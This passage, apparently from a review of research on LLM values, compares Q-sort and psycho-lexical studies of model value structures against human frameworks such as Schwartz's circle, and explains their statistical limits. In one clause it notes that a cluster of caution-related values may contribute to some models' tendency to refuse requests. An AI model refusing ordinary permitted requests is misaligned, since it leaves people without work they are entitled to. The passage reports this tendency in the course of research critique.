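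Thirty-five people from 22 countries ranked a set of statements. The researchers grouped people with similar rankings and found three viewpoints, which they named "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (8) and "Liberty & Accountability" (5). Removing any one person barely changed the viewpoints. Twelve models from four families ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures.

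The models' structure matched the human one poorly. The Procrustes match ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect and unrelated structures would score roughly 0.1. The distances between statements in the models' structure correlated with those in the human structure at between −0.04 and 0.18. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the rankings were so similar across runs that the researchers couldn't calculate a structure.

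Zheng and colleagues derived each model's structure from differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, whereas the human structure comes from differences between people. The differences between runs are mostly chance, as with the plain questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used, so these low scores don't show that the models' values are badly organised.

A simpler comparison in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with the closest of the three human viewpoints. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities differed from all three viewpoints. But the rankings may be unreliable. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at a temperature of zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature. Putting 140 statements in order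 in a single response may be too hard. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave the same ranking every time, but a model that copied the order of the list would also do that.

A Q-sort could test the structure of default values if each row came from a different model, just as each row of the human data came from a different person.

### Values in models' own words

Human theories could miss dimensions that matter only for models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from text that models had written. Software extracted statements that implied a value, named the values and removed near-duplicates. Another model then scored how strongly 33 models expressed each value in free text. Each of the 33 answered under 21 prompts, giving 693 rows of data.

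A principal component analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence (values such as confidence and achievement) and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. This pattern resembles the dimension of caution that may contribute to some models' tendency to refuse requests, and it has no obvious connection to the political left-right divide.

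Ye and colleagues then tested how well their system and Schwartz's explained the correlations between values. A better fit means a higher comparative fit index (CFI), which researchers usually want to be at least 0.90, and a lower root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA).

| System | CFI | RMSEA | Accuracy in predicting which of two models is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors from models' text | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |
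| Schwartz's four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |

The new system does better on the CFI and slightly worse on the RMSEA, but no system fits well. The comparison favours the new system because Ye and colleagues built it from half of the same data and dropped values that didn't fit neatly into a factor. They assigned those values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, without using his questionnaire. The differences in predicting safety are small compared with the uncertainty.

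The five factors may not reflect the models' own values either. The 21 prompts tell a model which value to emphasise, so much of the variation comes from the characters the models played. The factors also group words with similar meanings. Social responsibility, for example, includes "equity" and "equality", and a model that scores text for one will usually give a similar score for the other. The wording objection therefore applies to this system as much as to Schwartz's. Repeating the analysis on the 33 models' default answers would remove the characters' influence, but it would leave very few rows for so many values.

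### Comparing the yardsticks

The table compares these reference structures with the left–right axis and the Inglehart–Welzel map of countries.

| Yardstick | Source population | Dimensions | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right axis | American voters and legislators | Usually 1 | Whether a model leans towards one party's positions | Ignores views that don't divide the parties |
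| Inglehart–Welzel map | National averages | 2 | Differences over religion, authority, trust and self-expression | Describes countries much better than individuals |
| Schwartz's circle | Individuals in 49 cultural groups | 2, with 10 or 19 values | Whether compatible values rise together and opposing ones trade off | The questionnaire's wording produces much of the circle |
| Moral foundations | Americans | 6 concerns in two main groups | Which kinds of wrongdoing a model judges most harshly | Six companies supply all the models, so one company can create a component |
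| Q-sort | 35 people | 3 viewpoints | Priorities when a model can't endorse everything | Small human sample, and model structures that come from repeated runs |
| Factors from models' text | 33 models under 21 prompts | 5 | Patterns that human theories leave out | The prompts and the scoring model shape the factors |

The numbers of dimensions in the table aren't comparable, because the methods use different items and count different things. A fair comparison would give every questionnaire to the same large set of models, without assigning them characters, and average the answers over many wordings. Researchers would fit each value system to some developers' models, then use it to predict how the other developers' models answer questions not used in the fitting. These predictions would also have to be more accurate than predictions based only on how similarly the questions are worded. If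 Schwartz's values met both requirements and a left–right axis did not, his circle would describe how models differ better than the axis does.
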